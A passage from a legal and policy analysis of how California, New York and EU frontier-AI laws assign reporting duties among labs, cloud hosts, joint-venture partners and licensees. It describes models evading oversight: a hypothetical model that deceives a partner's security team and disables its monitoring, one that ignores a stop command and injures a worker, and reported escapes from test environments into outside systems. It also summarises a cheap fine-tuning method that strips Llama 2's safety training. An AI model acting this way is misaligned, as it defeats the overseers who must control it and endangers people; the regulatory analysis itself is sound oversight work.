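The framework doesn't have to name the hosts or the sites. But a lab must follow its own framework, so a careless host can put the lab in breach. If the lab promises that two people will approve every visit to a server room, and a host lets a technician in without both approvals, the lab has probably broken the law. Labs therefore have a reason to get their hosts' agreement before promising anything, and to keep the promises vague.

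The host can usually cut the power or the network connection as well. This could help if a model escaped the lab's control, because on-site staff could disconnect machines the lab could no longer manage remotely. It could do harm if the host acted by mistake, or in a commercial dispute, while the lab was using the machines to monitor a model for misuse. The state laws require a framework to cover how the lab responds to serious incidents, but not to identify who can switch off a rented cluster.

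A host may also discover an intrusion before the lab does. Its guards might find a strange device attached to a server while the lab's logs look normal. New York's 72-hour reporting deadline starts only when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has, so the host's knowledge alone doesn't start it. The host has no duty to report unless it is a frontier developer itself. New York will accept incident reports from members of the public, so an employee of the host could report voluntarily.

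The states also define the incident narrowly. A theft of weights counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, so a thief could copy an entire frontier model from a host's machines without triggering that part of the definition. The EU's AI Office treats a serious cybersecurity breach of the model or its physical infrastructure, including theft of the weights, as a reportable incident. The European rule suits rented compute better because it requires a warning while there may still be time to prevent the harm.

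### The example venture's two clusters

Suppose A rented 24,000 H100 chips from a cloud company that owns and runs the data centre, and B used 20,000 of its own. A's and B's parts of the training would then each take about 59 days.

| | A's rented cluster | B's own cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Owner and operator | The cloud company | B |
| Operations for the venture's model | 6×10^25 | 5×10^25 |
| Counts toward the EU total? | Yes, all of it | Yes, all of it |
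| Covered by the cluster test proposed in 2024? | Only if the cloud company's whole cluster passed the threshold | No, at a fifth of the threshold |
| Must a state safety framework cover its security? | Only if the developer is large | Only if the developer is large |

If the venture is the provider in the EU, it reports one compute total to the Commission, 1.1×10^26 operations, and doesn't have to say that the computation took place in two companies' data centres. It must still protect the weights in both, because the AI Act's security duty also covers the model's physical infrastructure.

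In California and New York, if the venture is the developer, its framework has to cover the weights on both clusters. If A alone is the developer, it is too small to need a framework, so nobody would have to publish how either of the two other companies whose machines hold the weights protects them.

The 2024 proposal might not have covered the training either. The combined run exceeded 10^26 operations, but the proposal had no rule for a run that two companies conduct together, so each could have argued that its own part was too small to count.

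The partners could fill much of this gap by contract. If an intruder got into A's rented machines, the cloud company would have to tell A, and A would have to tell the venture. A could require the cloud company to warn both A and the venture within a day, and the venture could require the same of B. The contracts should also settle who may order a shutdown. B and the cloud company will both have held copies of the weights by the time training ends, so the venture will need proof that they have deleted any copies it no longer wants them to keep.

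## Who reports on a licensed or modified model?

A lab can license a frontier model to another company without forming a joint venture or selling shares. The licensee may only be able to send the model questions, or it may receive a copy of the weights and retrain them. After retraining, the lab's safety test results may no longer apply to the version that customers use. The laws of California, New York and the EU differ on who must then report.

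### Four kinds of licence

Most business customers use a model through an *application programming interface* (API), which lets their software send requests to the model and receive answers. The customer never holds the weights. A lab can also let a cloud company host the model, which means the company keeps a copy of the weights on its own machines and runs the model for customers. A broader licence gives the licensee its own copy of the weights and the right to modify them. In an outright transfer, the buyer gets every right in the model, including the right to resell it.

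The table assumes that the lab's original model is above the thresholds.

| Arrangement | Who reports in California and New York | Who reports in the EU |
|---|---|---|
| Access through an API | The lab | The lab |
| Hosting by a cloud company | The lab | The lab |
| A copy of the weights, with the right to modify | The lab for the original; unclear for the licensee's version | The lab for the original; the licensee for its own version if it changed the model heavily |
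| Transfer of full ownership | Unclear | Unclear if the buyer gets only the model |

Davis Wright Tremaine describes a New York exemption for companies that *only* license or host other developers' models. The exemption may not cover a cloud company that also retrains a model for its customers.

If a licensee puts its own brand on an unmodified model in the EU, the European Commission still treats the lab that supplied the model as the provider. The licensee may have separate duties for the product it builds, such as a hiring tool.

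Some labs let customers fine-tune a model through the API. The customer uploads examples, and the lab trains a customised version and keeps the new weights. Whether the lab or the customer modified the model is then debatable. The Commission decides this case by case, and control of the weights may be an important factor, which points to the lab. The answer is probably the same under the American laws, since the lab runs the training and makes the new version available.

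### What counts as "substantially modified"

California and New York require a frontier developer to publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model". Neither state defines "substantially modified", but a large frontier developer must explain in its safety framework how it decides that a model has changed enough to need a new report. The New York State Senate's *Transparency requirements* (2026) contains this duty, and California's law has the same wording.

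Labs can therefore set different rules. One might publish a new report when further training exceeds 10% of the original compute, and another when the model scores much higher on tests of dangerous skills. Both rules could miss a serious change. In 2023 Simon Lermen and colleagues used a single graphics chip and less than $200 per model to undo the safety training of Meta's Llama 2 chat models. The modified models would answer most harmful requests, although the researchers had used almost no compute and hadn't tried to teach them anything new. A lab would catch such a change only if its rule also covered the model's safeguards.

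Smaller developers don't need a framework, so they don't have to publish any test. If Lab A were the only developer of the example venture's model, it would have to report substantially modified versions, but it wouldn't have to explain how it identified them. New York may bring some consistency for large developers. A new research centre at Binghamton University will help the state's AI office review their frameworks, according to the payments news site The Paypers.

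The laws are also unclear about whose modifications matter. *More on SB 53*, an essay published in the newsletter Out of Control before California passed the bill, raised the problem of a licensee that alters a model without the lab's involvement. The lab may not know about the change, and if it has published the weights, it may not know who made it. The essay warned that the lab could still be fined, and proposed a sentence excluding modifications by unaffiliated companies. California passed the bill without that sentence, and New York's text doesn't include it either.

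A lab that supplied the original weights probably doesn't have to report on a version that somebody else modified and released, because the duty arises when a developer deploys the modified version, and the lab hasn't done so. The framework rule also refers to the developer's own models. The lab's position is weaker if it hosts the licensee's version, since it then helps to make that version available.

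But if the lab doesn't have to report, perhaps nobody does. According to the essay, a company that customises another developer's model has no duties under SB 53. A reader objected that the law counts compute from the original training run as well as from later fine-tuning, so a licensee that fine-tunes a large model might be treated as having used all of it.

The New York State Senate's *Definitions* (2026) gives the reader's argument some support. It refers to modifications "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model", and the preceding model doesn't have to be the developer's own. But this only makes the *model* a frontier model. A separate condition still applies to the person's own computing power, and a licensee didn't use the computing power behind the original training run.

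Summaries of the law can hide this difficulty. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) says California's count includes later modifications to the model, but omits the words "the developer applies". Without them, anybody's modification would count.

The reporting duty applies to "a frontier developer" that deploys a substantially modified version of "an existing frontier model", and doesn't require the developer to have trained the original. Read literally, the text would require a licensee that is already a frontier developer because of another model to report on a rival's model that it had licensed, substantially modified and deployed. A bank that made the same changes would not have to report, because it isn't a frontier developer. A court might limit the duty to the developer's own models, but the literal reading would at least put the duty on a company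 that knows how to test such models.

### The EU's one-third rule

Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies another provider's model becomes the provider of the modified version if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The main sign of such a change is that the modification used more than a third of the compute that trained the original. For example, if training the original took 3×10^24 operations, a licensee becomes a provider by using more than 10^24 operations to modify it.

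The Commission set the threshold as a fraction because modifying a larger model takes more compute. Training a model with 1 trillion parameters on a given set of text takes about ten times as much compute as training one with 100 billion. A fixed threshold would therefore catch minor changes to large models but miss much more extensive changes to small ones.

A licensee may not know how much compute the original took. If it can't be expected to know the figure and can't estimate it, the Commission substitutes one of two fixed thresholds:

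- about 3.3×10^24 operations, a third of the systemic-risk threshold, if the original model poses systemic risk
- about 3.3×10^22 operations, a third of the threshold for a general-purpose model, if it doesn't

A licensee that becomes a provider has to document only its modification, including any new training data. Its copyright policy and public training data summary need to cover only the data it added. A licensee based outside the EU must also appoint a representative in the EU.

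If the original model posed systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified one does too. The licensee then has the same duties as any other provider of such a model, including notifying the Commission and reporting serious incidents. The Commission reasons that the original provider can't reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change the risks.

The one-third test doesn't apply to the original provider's own work. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) notes that under an earlier draft, a lab's later training could have created a new model. In the final version, everything the provider does after the start of the main training run belongs to the same model, and the provider updates its existing documents. The same is true of work another company does on the provider's behalf, so a contractor could double the compute behind a lab's model without becoming a provider.

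According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, modifiers will become providers only in exceptional cases. Few modifications are large enough at present, according to the guidelines, but the number could grow as companies use more compute on them. This spares thousands of businesses that make small adjustments from providers' obligations, but it also leaves out cheap changes that remove a model's safeguards, like those made to Llama 2. The Commission could still act in such a case, because the one-third threshold is only indicative and the underlying question is whether the risk has changed significantly. But a licensee well below the threshold would have good reason to think it wasn't a provider.

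### A licensee that adds 2×10^25 operations

Suppose a lab trains a model with 9×10^25 operations and licenses the weights to a software company. The software company trains the model further, using 2×10^25 operations, and sells the result. This further training would take about 23 days on the 20,000 chips that Company B used in the example venture. The modified model's training would total 1.1×10^26 operations, the same as the venture's model.

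In California and New York, the lab has no duties for its original model because training it took fewer than 10^26 operations. The modified model passes that threshold if the original run counts toward its total, but the software company used only 2×10^25 operations itself. On the most natural reading, the modified model is a frontier model with no frontier developer, so nobody has to publish a transparency report or report an incident.

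Two arguments could put the duty on someone. First, the software company would be a frontier developer if a court accepted the reader's argument and credited the company with the whole 1.1×10^26 operations. Second, in New York, the two companies might be a "group of persons acting in concert". This is plausible if they planned the whole training programme together, but an ordinary licence between a seller and a customer is weak evidence of joint action. Illinois has a better argument that the software company is the developer, because its wording has no separate condition on the person's own computing.

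In the EU, the lab must report on the original model because its training compute, 9×10^25 FLOP, is nine times the threshold for systemic risk. The software company would become a provider of the modified model if it added more than a third of the original's compute, which is 3×10^25 FLOP. It adds 2×10^25, so it doesn't become one. The next table shows what happens if it adds more.

| The licensee adds | Total behind the modified model | Is the licensee a frontier developer if only its own compute counts? | Does the licensee become an EU provider? |
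|---|---|---|---|
| 2×10^25 | 1.1×10^26 | No | No |
| 4×10^25 | 1.3×10^26 | No | Yes |
| 1.1×10^26 | 2×10^26 | Yes | Yes |

The EU result in the first row holds only if the software company knows or can estimate the lab's figure. If the lab keeps the figure secret and the company can't estimate it, the threshold falls from 3×10^25 to about 3.3×10^24 operations. The company's 2×10^25 operations would then be about six times the threshold, and it would have to notify the Commission and meet all the duties for a model with systemic risk.

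The software company might be able to avoid this by estimating the original model's training compute as 6 × parameters × training tokens, if that formula applies to the model's design. The company can count the parameters from the weights. If there are 1 trillion, it needs evidence that the lab trained the model on at least 10 trillion tokens. The original training compute would then be at least 6×10^25 operations, so 2×10^25 would be at most a third of it. It would be simpler for the licence to state the lab's compute figure. Orrick also advises original providers to consider new contract terms, such as requiring licensees to share information about how the modified model performs.

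The EU also has a small gap. Suppose the original model took 8×10^24 operations, just below the systemic-risk threshold, and the licensee adds 2.5×10^24. The total of 1.05×10^25 is above the threshold, but the licensee has added less than a third of the original compute. The lab doesn't have to submit a notification for its model, and the licensee doesn't count as the provider of the modified one. This can happen only if the original took between 7.5×10^24 and 10^25 operations. The guidelines also have no rule for adding up several rounds of modification, so each licensee in a chain could stay below one third.

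A partner in a joint venture can also be a licensee. If the example venture gives Company B a copy of its model, B might train its own version with another 6×10^25 operations. B ran 5×10^25 operations for the original, so its total would be 1.1×10^26, and it could be a frontier developer even on the strictest count. In the EU, B would become the provider of its version, because 6×10^25 is more than a third of the 1.1×10^26 operations used to train the original model. If B did the same work on the venture's behalf, the venture would remain the provider.

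*Distillation*, training a smaller model on a larger one's outputs, is harder to fit into these rules. A licensee that distilled the venture's model with 5×10^24 operations would have a new model well below the American threshold. In the EU it would have the basic duties of a provider but wouldn't be presumed to have a model with systemic risk, because the compute that trained the larger model doesn't count. An earlier version of New York's law, the State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), would have treated a model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model itself if its compute cost more than $5 million. The version that takes effect in January has no such rule.

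### Microsoft's licence from OpenAI

Microsoft owns shares in OpenAI and has one of the broadest known licences to a frontier lab's work. When the companies announced new terms in October 2025, they said Microsoft kept its rights to OpenAI's model architecture, model weights and fine-tuning code. Microsoft therefore appears to have what it needs to modify the models itself.

The October announcement also limited modification, though not for ordinary products. If Microsoft used OpenAI's intellectual property to develop *artificial general intelligence*, broadly AI that matches people at most valuable work, compute thresholds would apply to the resulting models. The companies said these thresholds were much larger than the systems behind the leading models of the time, but gave no figures.

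When Microsoft launched its AI-powered Bing search engine in February 2023, it said that the service used an OpenAI model "customized specifically for search". It didn't say which company had customised the model or how much compute that had taken. Under today's laws, those two facts could determine who had to report on the Bing version.

According to its documentation for the Azure cloud service, Microsoft runs the OpenAI models on its own infrastructure, separately from the services that OpenAI operates. This changes little about who reports on an unmodified model, because OpenAI remains the developer in the United States and the provider in the EU, and its published system card describes the same weights.

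In 2023, Microsoft and OpenAI said that a joint Deployment Safety Board had to approve any model above a certain level of capability before either company released it. But Microsoft confirmed in 2024 that it had tested an early version of GPT-4 with some Bing users in India before the board had reviewed it. In their October 2025 announcement, the companies referred to "appropriate safety guardrails" for some future models, but they didn't explain who would test a version that Microsoft had modified.

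If Microsoft substantially modified an OpenAI frontier model today, its duties in California would depend largely on whether it had also trained a frontier model of its own. If it had, it would have a duty under the literal reading. Otherwise, it would clearly become a frontier developer only if it used more than 10^26 operations on the modification. In the EU, it would become the provider of the new version once the modification used more than one third of the compute OpenAI used to train the original.

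### Apple's use of Gemini

Apple and Google announced a multi-year collaboration in a short joint statement on 12 January 2026. The next generation of Apple Foundation Models, which power features such as Siri, would be "based on Google's Gemini models and cloud technology".

"Based on" could mean that Google trains a special version of Gemini to Apple's specifications, that Apple receives the weights of an existing model and trains them further, or that Apple distils a smaller model from Gemini's outputs. The statement doesn't specify which arrangement the companies chose, who would do the additional training or how much compute it would take.

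The reporting duties would depend on who did the training. If Google trained a special version using more than 10^26 operations, it would clearly be the frontier developer, but its duty to publish a report would depend on whether supplying the model to Apple counted as deployment. If Apple did the additional training, it would be in the same position as the software company in the worked example, because its annual revenue of more than $400 billion would not by itself make it a frontier developer.

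In the EU, Apple could become the provider of a model without doing any training. If it ordered a new model from Google and sold it as Apple Foundation Models, it would be the provider because it had the model developed and marketed it under its own name. If Google instead supplied an existing Gemini model, Google would be the provider unless Apple modified the model using more than one third of the compute used to train the original.

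Apple and Google said in their statement that Apple's AI features would continue to run on Apple's devices and on Private Cloud Compute, its system for processing requests on servers without giving Apple access to users' data. They didn't explain there how Google's "cloud technology" fits into this. They mentioned a "careful evaluation" by Apple, but only as the reason Apple considered Google's technology the most capable choice. They didn't mention safety tests of the finished models or say who was responsible for them.

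### Selling the model outright

If the example venture, as a large frontier developer, sold its model to a hospital group, it would have to renew its ownership statement in New York. The New York State Senate's text doesn't list the buyer's name among the statement's required contents, but the state's AI office could ask for it on the form.

The hospital group's duties are much less clear. The group neither trained the model nor initiated its training, so it doesn't fit the definition of a frontier developer. The venture remains a frontier developer after the sale because it trained the model, although it may no longer control the weights or know who uses them.

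Under the original RAISE Act, which New York's legislature passed in 2025, a buyer became the "large developer" if it received full intellectual property rights to the model, including the right to resell it, and the seller kept none. The buyer then took on all the developer's responsibilities, so the hospital group would have had to publish a safety protocol before deploying the model and report safety incidents within 72 hours.

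The 2025 rule was weak because it applied only if the seller kept no rights to the model. A seller that kept a licence to use the model in its own products would have remained responsible, even after handing over the weights and every other right. But the rule did settle who was responsible after a complete sale. The 2026 amendments repealed and replaced the whole 2025 article, according to the New York State Senate, and the new definitions have no rule for buyers. California's definitions, in Counsel Stack's copy, have none either.

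A buyer might still be liable under New York's new text. The $1,000-a-day penalty applies to "any person" who develops, deploys or operates a "large frontier model" in the state without a current ownership statement. The hospital group would be operating the model. But the Act doesn't define "large frontier model" and requires only large frontier developers to file, so the group could argue that it had no statement to submit.

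The Commission's guidelines give no example of a sale. If the venture had already put the model on the EU market under its own name, it would still be the provider that first did so. If the hospital group bought the model before its release and then launched it, the group would have put its name on a model it neither developed nor ordered.

It is clearer who reports if the buyer acquires the company instead of the model. If the hospital group bought all the shares in the venture, the venture would still be the developer and the provider, and it would keep its documents, contracts and duties. The group would control the venture, so the group's revenue would count toward the $500 million threshold, and New York would require a new ownership statement naming the group.

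## Which deployments and incidents must be reported when a partner runs the model?

In California and New York, a developer must publish a transparency report for a new frontier model by the time it first lets a "third party" use, change or copy the model or build it into other software. The access needn't be paid or public, so giving it privately to a single company can trigger this requirement.

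The meaning of "third party" matters most between the end of training and the public launch, because partners and investors are often the first outsiders to use a model. Once a developer has published its report, it can supply the same model to more companies without publishing another.

### Who counts as a third party

Neither state defines the term. It could cover every separate company, or only those that aren't the developer's affiliates. The table shows how both readings apply to a lab that is the sole developer of a model.

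| Who receives the model | If every separate company is a third party | If affiliates are not third parties |
|---|---|---|
| A wholly owned subsidiary | Third party | Not a third party |
| A venture the lab owns 60% of | Third party | Not a third party, if the 60% brings control |
| A venture the lab owns 40% of | Third party | Third party, unless a contract gives the lab control |
| An investor with early access | Third party | Third party, unless it controls the lab |

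A court would probably treat a wholly owned subsidiary as part of the lab. Companies often employ their foreign staff through local subsidiaries, so under the first reading a San Francisco lab would deploy a model by letting the accountants in its London office use it. The text does give that reading some support, since both legislatures defined "affiliate" for the revenue test but didn't exclude affiliates from "third party".

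The 60% venture is harder because an outside company owns the other 40%. If that company sends its own employees to work at the venture, people outside the lab's group will be using the model, so the lab's safest course is to publish the report before they start.

An investor usually counts as a third party on either reading. *SoftBank to Add $30 Billion Investment into OpenAI* (The Japan News, February 2026) reported that new funding would raise SoftBank's stake in OpenAI to about 13%. OpenAI would still have to publish a transparency report before letting SoftBank's staff use an unreleased frontier model for their ordinary work.

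### Access for development or evaluation

Both laws exclude access given mainly for "developing or evaluating the frontier model". Without this exception, a lab would have to publish its report before outside testers had produced the results that belong in it. In the example venture, the exception would also cover Company B's engineers while they helped train the model.

Customer trials are less clear, because neither law specifies whose evaluation counts. A bank that tries a model for a month before buying it is evaluating the model in one sense. If such trials qualify, a lab could give hundreds of companies private access without publishing anything. A court could instead ask whether the recipients mainly study the model or mainly use it for their normal work. Under that test, an investor whose analysts write memos with the model and occasionally send comments to the lab would be a third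 party using a deployed model.

### Internal use and the confidential summaries

If a partner isn't a third party, its use of the model may count as the developer's own internal use. The consulting firm ML Strategies points out that both states' laws apply even to frontier models that a company uses only internally. Such a model never needs a transparency report, so the government learns about it mainly from the summaries that large frontier developers send about every three months.

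Each summary covers any assessment the developer has made of catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the developer's oversight. In New York, current guidance sets the deadline at 30 days after each calendar quarter ends, according to National Law Review. A summary for January to March 2027 would be due by 30 April.

In California, the summaries go to the Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) through a secure portal, described in Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. Under the state's law, as published by AGORA, only staff with a specific need to know may see them. New York has a similar limit, but its office may share summaries with other government bodies. California's law expressly allows officials to pass on incident reports and whistleblowers' reports, but that provision doesn't mention the summaries.

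The public can't obtain the summaries through a records request in either state. There is a good reason for this, since a summary might describe weaknesses in a lab's monitoring that a spy or thief could exploit. But it also means outsiders can't tell whether a lab has left out a partner with thousands of users.

California and New York will publish annual reports, mainly about incidents. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* lists California's first as due on 1 January 2027. New York's first is due a year later. New York's report must contain anonymised information about incidents and may include anything else the office considers relevant to the safety of frontier models, so it could describe internal use in general terms.

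Neither state defines "internal use" either. If the phrase covered only the developer's own employees, and affiliates weren't third parties, use by a 60% venture's staff would be neither deployment nor internal use, and the developer wouldn't have to report it in either document. Treating everyone who isn't a third party as an internal user would avoid this. The developer would then include the 60% venture's staff in its assessments, and would publish a transparency report before giving the model to a 40% venture that it didn't control.

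The lab would still need the venture to tell it how employees use the model. The risk depends on whether they only ask it questions or also let it run commands on the company's computers, and the lab may not know which.

### What counts as a critical safety incident

The duty to report critical safety incidents applies to models that nobody has deployed as well as to those on sale. California and New York use the same definition, which covers four kinds of event:

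- someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or takes them, and this results in death or bodily injury
- a catastrophic risk, as the laws define it, materialises and causes harm
- loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury
- a frontier model deceives its developer in order to undermine the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk

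The deception rule is the only one that doesn't require anyone to have suffered harm. It excludes deception during an evaluation designed to provoke it, and it refers only to the *developer's* controls. Suppose Lab A develops a model, and partner B runs it and uses its own system to monitor it. If the model deceives B's security team and switches off B's monitoring, the rule, read literally, doesn't cover the event, because the model hasn't deceived A. The definition of catastrophic risk does cover a model that evades the control of its "user", but such an evasion is reportable under the second rule only after it has caused harm.

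The definition may also miss serious break-ins, because one that injures nobody is reportable only if it causes harm on the catastrophic scale or fits the deception rule. In 2026 OpenAI admitted that one of its models had escaped a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had left their test environments and entered the systems of three outside organisations. OpenAI has since asked California to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could bypass another company's security and expose its confidential information.

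A developer must report an incident "pertaining to one or more of its frontier models". "Its frontier models" most naturally means any models the developer trained, wherever the incident happened and whoever was running the model. The duty falls on developers rather than owners, and A remains a developer of any model it trained. A would therefore have only a weak argument that the model belonged to the venture once the venture had started selling it.

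### Deadlines in California, New York and the EU

| | California | New York | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Frontier developers | Frontier developers | Providers of models with systemic risk |
| What starts the deadline | The developer discovers the incident | The developer determines that an incident has occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe so | Under the voluntary code, the provider becomes aware of its model's involvement |
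| Ordinary deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code |
| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours, to a suitable authority such as the police | The same | No separate deadline |

Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) explains that New York's 24-hour warning doesn't replace the 72-hour report. The first report can be short. Both states ask for the event's date, why it qualifies, a brief description and whether it involved internal use, and a developer may amend the report later.

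The EU's AI Act defines a serious incident more broadly than the state laws do. Its definition covers a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and a breach of the EU's rules on fundamental rights. Under the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, a provider has 2 days to report a disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for the other harms. Providers should also give users and companies that build on their models a way to report incidents directly.

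### When the partner sees the problem first

Suppose A is the developer, and B runs the model in one of its factories. At 9 a.m. on Monday 1 March 2027, the model ignores a command to stop, and a machine under its control breaks a worker's arm. The same day, B's engineers work out what happened. At 9 a.m. on Friday 5 March, they email A that a worker was hurt while the model was running, but they don't send the full logs until 9 a.m. on Monday 22 March.

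| What starts A's deadline | New York report due | California report due |
|---|---|---|
| B's knowledge on 1 March | 4 March | 16 March |
| The email on 5 March | 8 March | 20 March |
| The logs on 22 March | 25 March | 6 April |

The New York deadline could well start on 5 March, because the email might give A reason to believe that an incident had occurred. In California, A would have a stronger argument that it discovered the incident only on 22 March, when the logs showed a loss of control. If so, A could report on 6 April, 36 days after the injury, and still meet California's deadline.

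The 24-hour rule has the same weakness. If the machine remained dangerous, A would have to warn an authority only after discovering the danger. If A discovered it on 22 March, the warning would be due the next day, three weeks after B's engineers understood the problem.

B's knowledge could sometimes count as A's. Courts generally treat what an agent learns in the course of its work as known to the company it works for. If B was running the model on A's behalf, A may have legally known of the incident on 1 March. This would not apply if B was using the model for its own business. If the venture were the developer, its deadline might start when the directors B appointed learned of the incident.

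B could use the public reporting channel in California or New York without waiting for A. But those states have to review reports only from frontier developers, and may ignore others.

New York's Department of Financial Services already addresses a similar problem in cybersecurity. It requires the banks, insurers and other companies it regulates to report certain incidents at their affiliates and outside suppliers as well as their own. According to Big I New York's *Reporting Cybersecurity Incidents*, guidance for insurance agents, the 72-hour reporting period can start when a supplier tells the company about a breach. Because a company can't report a supplier's incident until it hears about it, the department also requires companies to have policies on when their suppliers must notify them. It could add a similar requirement to its rules for frontier developers.

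### Contract terms that would close the gap

Until then, the partners can agree on their own deadlines. A contract between A and B could include these terms:

- B tells A within 12 hours of suspecting an incident, without waiting to confirm the cause.
- The contract lists the events that require a warning, such as any injury near a machine the model controls, missing weights or disabled monitoring, so that B's staff don't have to interpret the law.
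- B keeps the relevant logs and gives A access to them within a day.
- B may contact the police or a state office itself, and no confidentiality clause prevents this.
- B's contractors accept the same duties.
- B reports within 10 days of the end of each quarter how many people use the model and what systems it can reach.

The first term would have the greatest effect. If B's warning gave A reason to believe that an incident had occurred, New York would receive a report within 84 hours of B's first suspicion, instead of up to 24 days as in the factory example. With the quarterly report, a large developer would have 20 days to prepare its summary for New York.

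The lab may not welcome early warnings from its partner, because each one could start a legal deadline. But if it doesn't hear about accidents, it can't fix its model or warn its other customers. Its contract with the partner should also name one company to file the report, and require that company to send the others a copy so they can check that it was filed.

### Microsoft's test of GPT-4 in India

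In 2022, Microsoft began testing GPT-4 in India in a new version of its Bing search engine, before the Deployment Safety Board it shared with OpenAI had reviewed the model. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, described the test to The New York Times in 2024. He said the board learned of it from reports that Bing was behaving strangely towards users, and did nothing to stop a wider release.

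Microsoft changed its account of the Indian tests. In 2023 it told Semafor that it had started testing a chat feature in India in late 2020, using "earlier models". When Kokotajlo's claims appeared, according to the NZ Herald, Microsoft spokesperson Frank Shaw said the tests hadn't used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. The Indian newspaper Madhyamam says Microsoft confirmed the claims after a later investigation by The New Yorker. But The Lowdown Blog (2024), which reposted the Times story that June, says Shaw "initially denied" the claims, which suggests that Microsoft had changed its position by then.

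OpenAI doesn't appear to have published its own account. According to Madhyamam, OpenAI had reportedly advised against the test. Tasha McCauley, a member of OpenAI's board, heard about the test informally after a board meeting at which Sam Altman, the chief executive, hadn't mentioned it. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, an article by the education company DeepLearning.AI about a book by the journalist Keach Hagey, also says that Altman failed to tell the directors.

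Outside estimates put GPT-4's training at about 2×10^25 operations, too few for the American laws to cover it even today. For a larger model, OpenAI's duty to report would depend on why it had given Microsoft access. Supplying the model mainly for Microsoft to evaluate wouldn't count as deployment. If Microsoft then gave real users access, it is unclear whether OpenAI would have to report from that moment. Microsoft would have to report only if it was also a frontier developer.

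The strange behaviour wouldn't have been a critical safety incident, because nobody reported an injury or a model undermining OpenAI's controls. But if a large developer had promised in its published framework that a joint board would approve every release, a partner that skipped the board could put the developer in breach.

### OpenAI and SoftBank's venture in Japan

Reporting is simpler for the joint venture that OpenAI and SoftBank announced in February 2025, because it sells models that OpenAI has already released. The companies launched it that November as SB OAI Japan, and each owns half. It planned to start selling Crystal intelligence, a package that combines OpenAI's business products with local installation and support, in 2026. SoftBank's own companies were to be among the first users.

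Equal ownership doesn't show who runs the venture day to day, and the partners don't appear to have published which side has the final say. If neither side has it, the venture isn't OpenAI's affiliate and counts as a third party. This classification would matter if the venture's staff received a new model before anyone else, but it makes little difference for a model OpenAI has already launched, because that model's transparency report is already public.

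The venture doesn't appear to publish its own safety documents, so its customers have to rely on OpenAI's safety framework and the system card for the model they use. Those documents wouldn't normally describe how the venture's engineers connect the model to a Japanese customer's payroll or factory systems. If the venture retrained a model heavily, the rules on modified versions would apply too.

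OpenAI could still have to report an accident in Osaka to California and New York. The text of California's incident-reporting duty sets no geographical limit, and once New York's law covers a model, its reporting duty isn't limited to incidents in New York. OpenAI would therefore need the venture's support desk in Japan to pass on serious complaints quickly, even at weekends, because the 72-hour reporting period includes them.

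### The example venture before its public launch

Suppose A and B finish training their model on 1 February 2027. A's staff start using it on 1 March to write code for A's other products. B gives it to 10,000 employees on 1 April, and the venture begins selling it on 1 June. The table shows the most likely result under New York's rules, assuming that affiliates aren't third parties.

| Who is the developer? | A's use from 1 March | B's use from 1 April |
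|---|---|---|
| The venture | Deployment, so the full transparency report is due by 1 March | Internal use, so a summary of any risk assessment is due by 30 July |
| A alone | Internal use, but A is too small to send summaries | Deployment, so a basic transparency report is due by 1 April |
| A and B separately | Internal use by A, which is too small to send summaries | Internal use by B, so a summary of any risk assessment is due by 30 July |

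If the venture is the developer, the two partners get different treatment because B controls the venture and A doesn't. A's staff built the model, but they become third parties once they use it for A's own business. The public would then learn about the model and its risk assessments three months before the launch. If the partners wanted to keep the model secret until June, A would have to limit its staff to developing and testing it.

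If A is the only developer, the state receives no summary for March, although A's staff are using a frontier model that no outsider knows about. If A and B are separate developers, neither has to publish anything until the launch. The state receives a confidential summary from B, but it covers only B's 10,000 employees.

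## What do labs' own safety documents cover?

A lab's safety documents set their own reporting boundary through a scope clause, usually a few lines near the start, that states which models and uses the lab's promises apply to. Large frontier developers must follow their published frameworks, so a narrow clause also limits what a regulator can hold the lab to.

OpenAI and Anthropic each keep two safety frameworks. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is its framework under California's SB 53 and the public summary of its framework under the EU's code of practice. Its older Preparedness Framework sometimes goes further than the law and doesn't depend on compute thresholds, so it can apply to a dangerous model that took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Anthropic wrote a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and other legal requirements, and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a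 voluntary statement of best practice. Anthropic says the compliance framework covers weapons, cyberattacks, sabotage by AI and loss of control "for our frontier models".

A lab can change a voluntary policy as it likes, but it must publish and justify any material change to a compliance framework. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause development if their models approached certain danger levels.

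### Scope clauses at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI

The table compares OpenAI's compliance framework with version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), dated 17 April, and xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), which took effect on 30 June. xAI, Elon Musk's AI lab, has since become SpaceXAI.

| | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | SpaceXAI |
|---|---|---|---|
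| Companies named | OpenAI OpCo LLC for the US; OpenAI Ireland Limited for the EU | "Google", in the overview and scope clause | xAI LLC |
| Models covered | Frontier models under SB 53; models with systemic risk under the AI Act | "Frontier AI models" | xAI's "frontier AI models, such as Grok" |
| Other labs' models that it hosts or sells | Not mentioned | Not mentioned in the scope clause | Not mentioned |
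| Partner and government deployments | Not mentioned | Low-risk access for a few "trusted testers" may skip one assessment | May reserve full functions for "trusted parties, partners, and government agencies" |
| Internal use | Covered "in some cases" | Depends on the type and level of risk | Covered in general terms |
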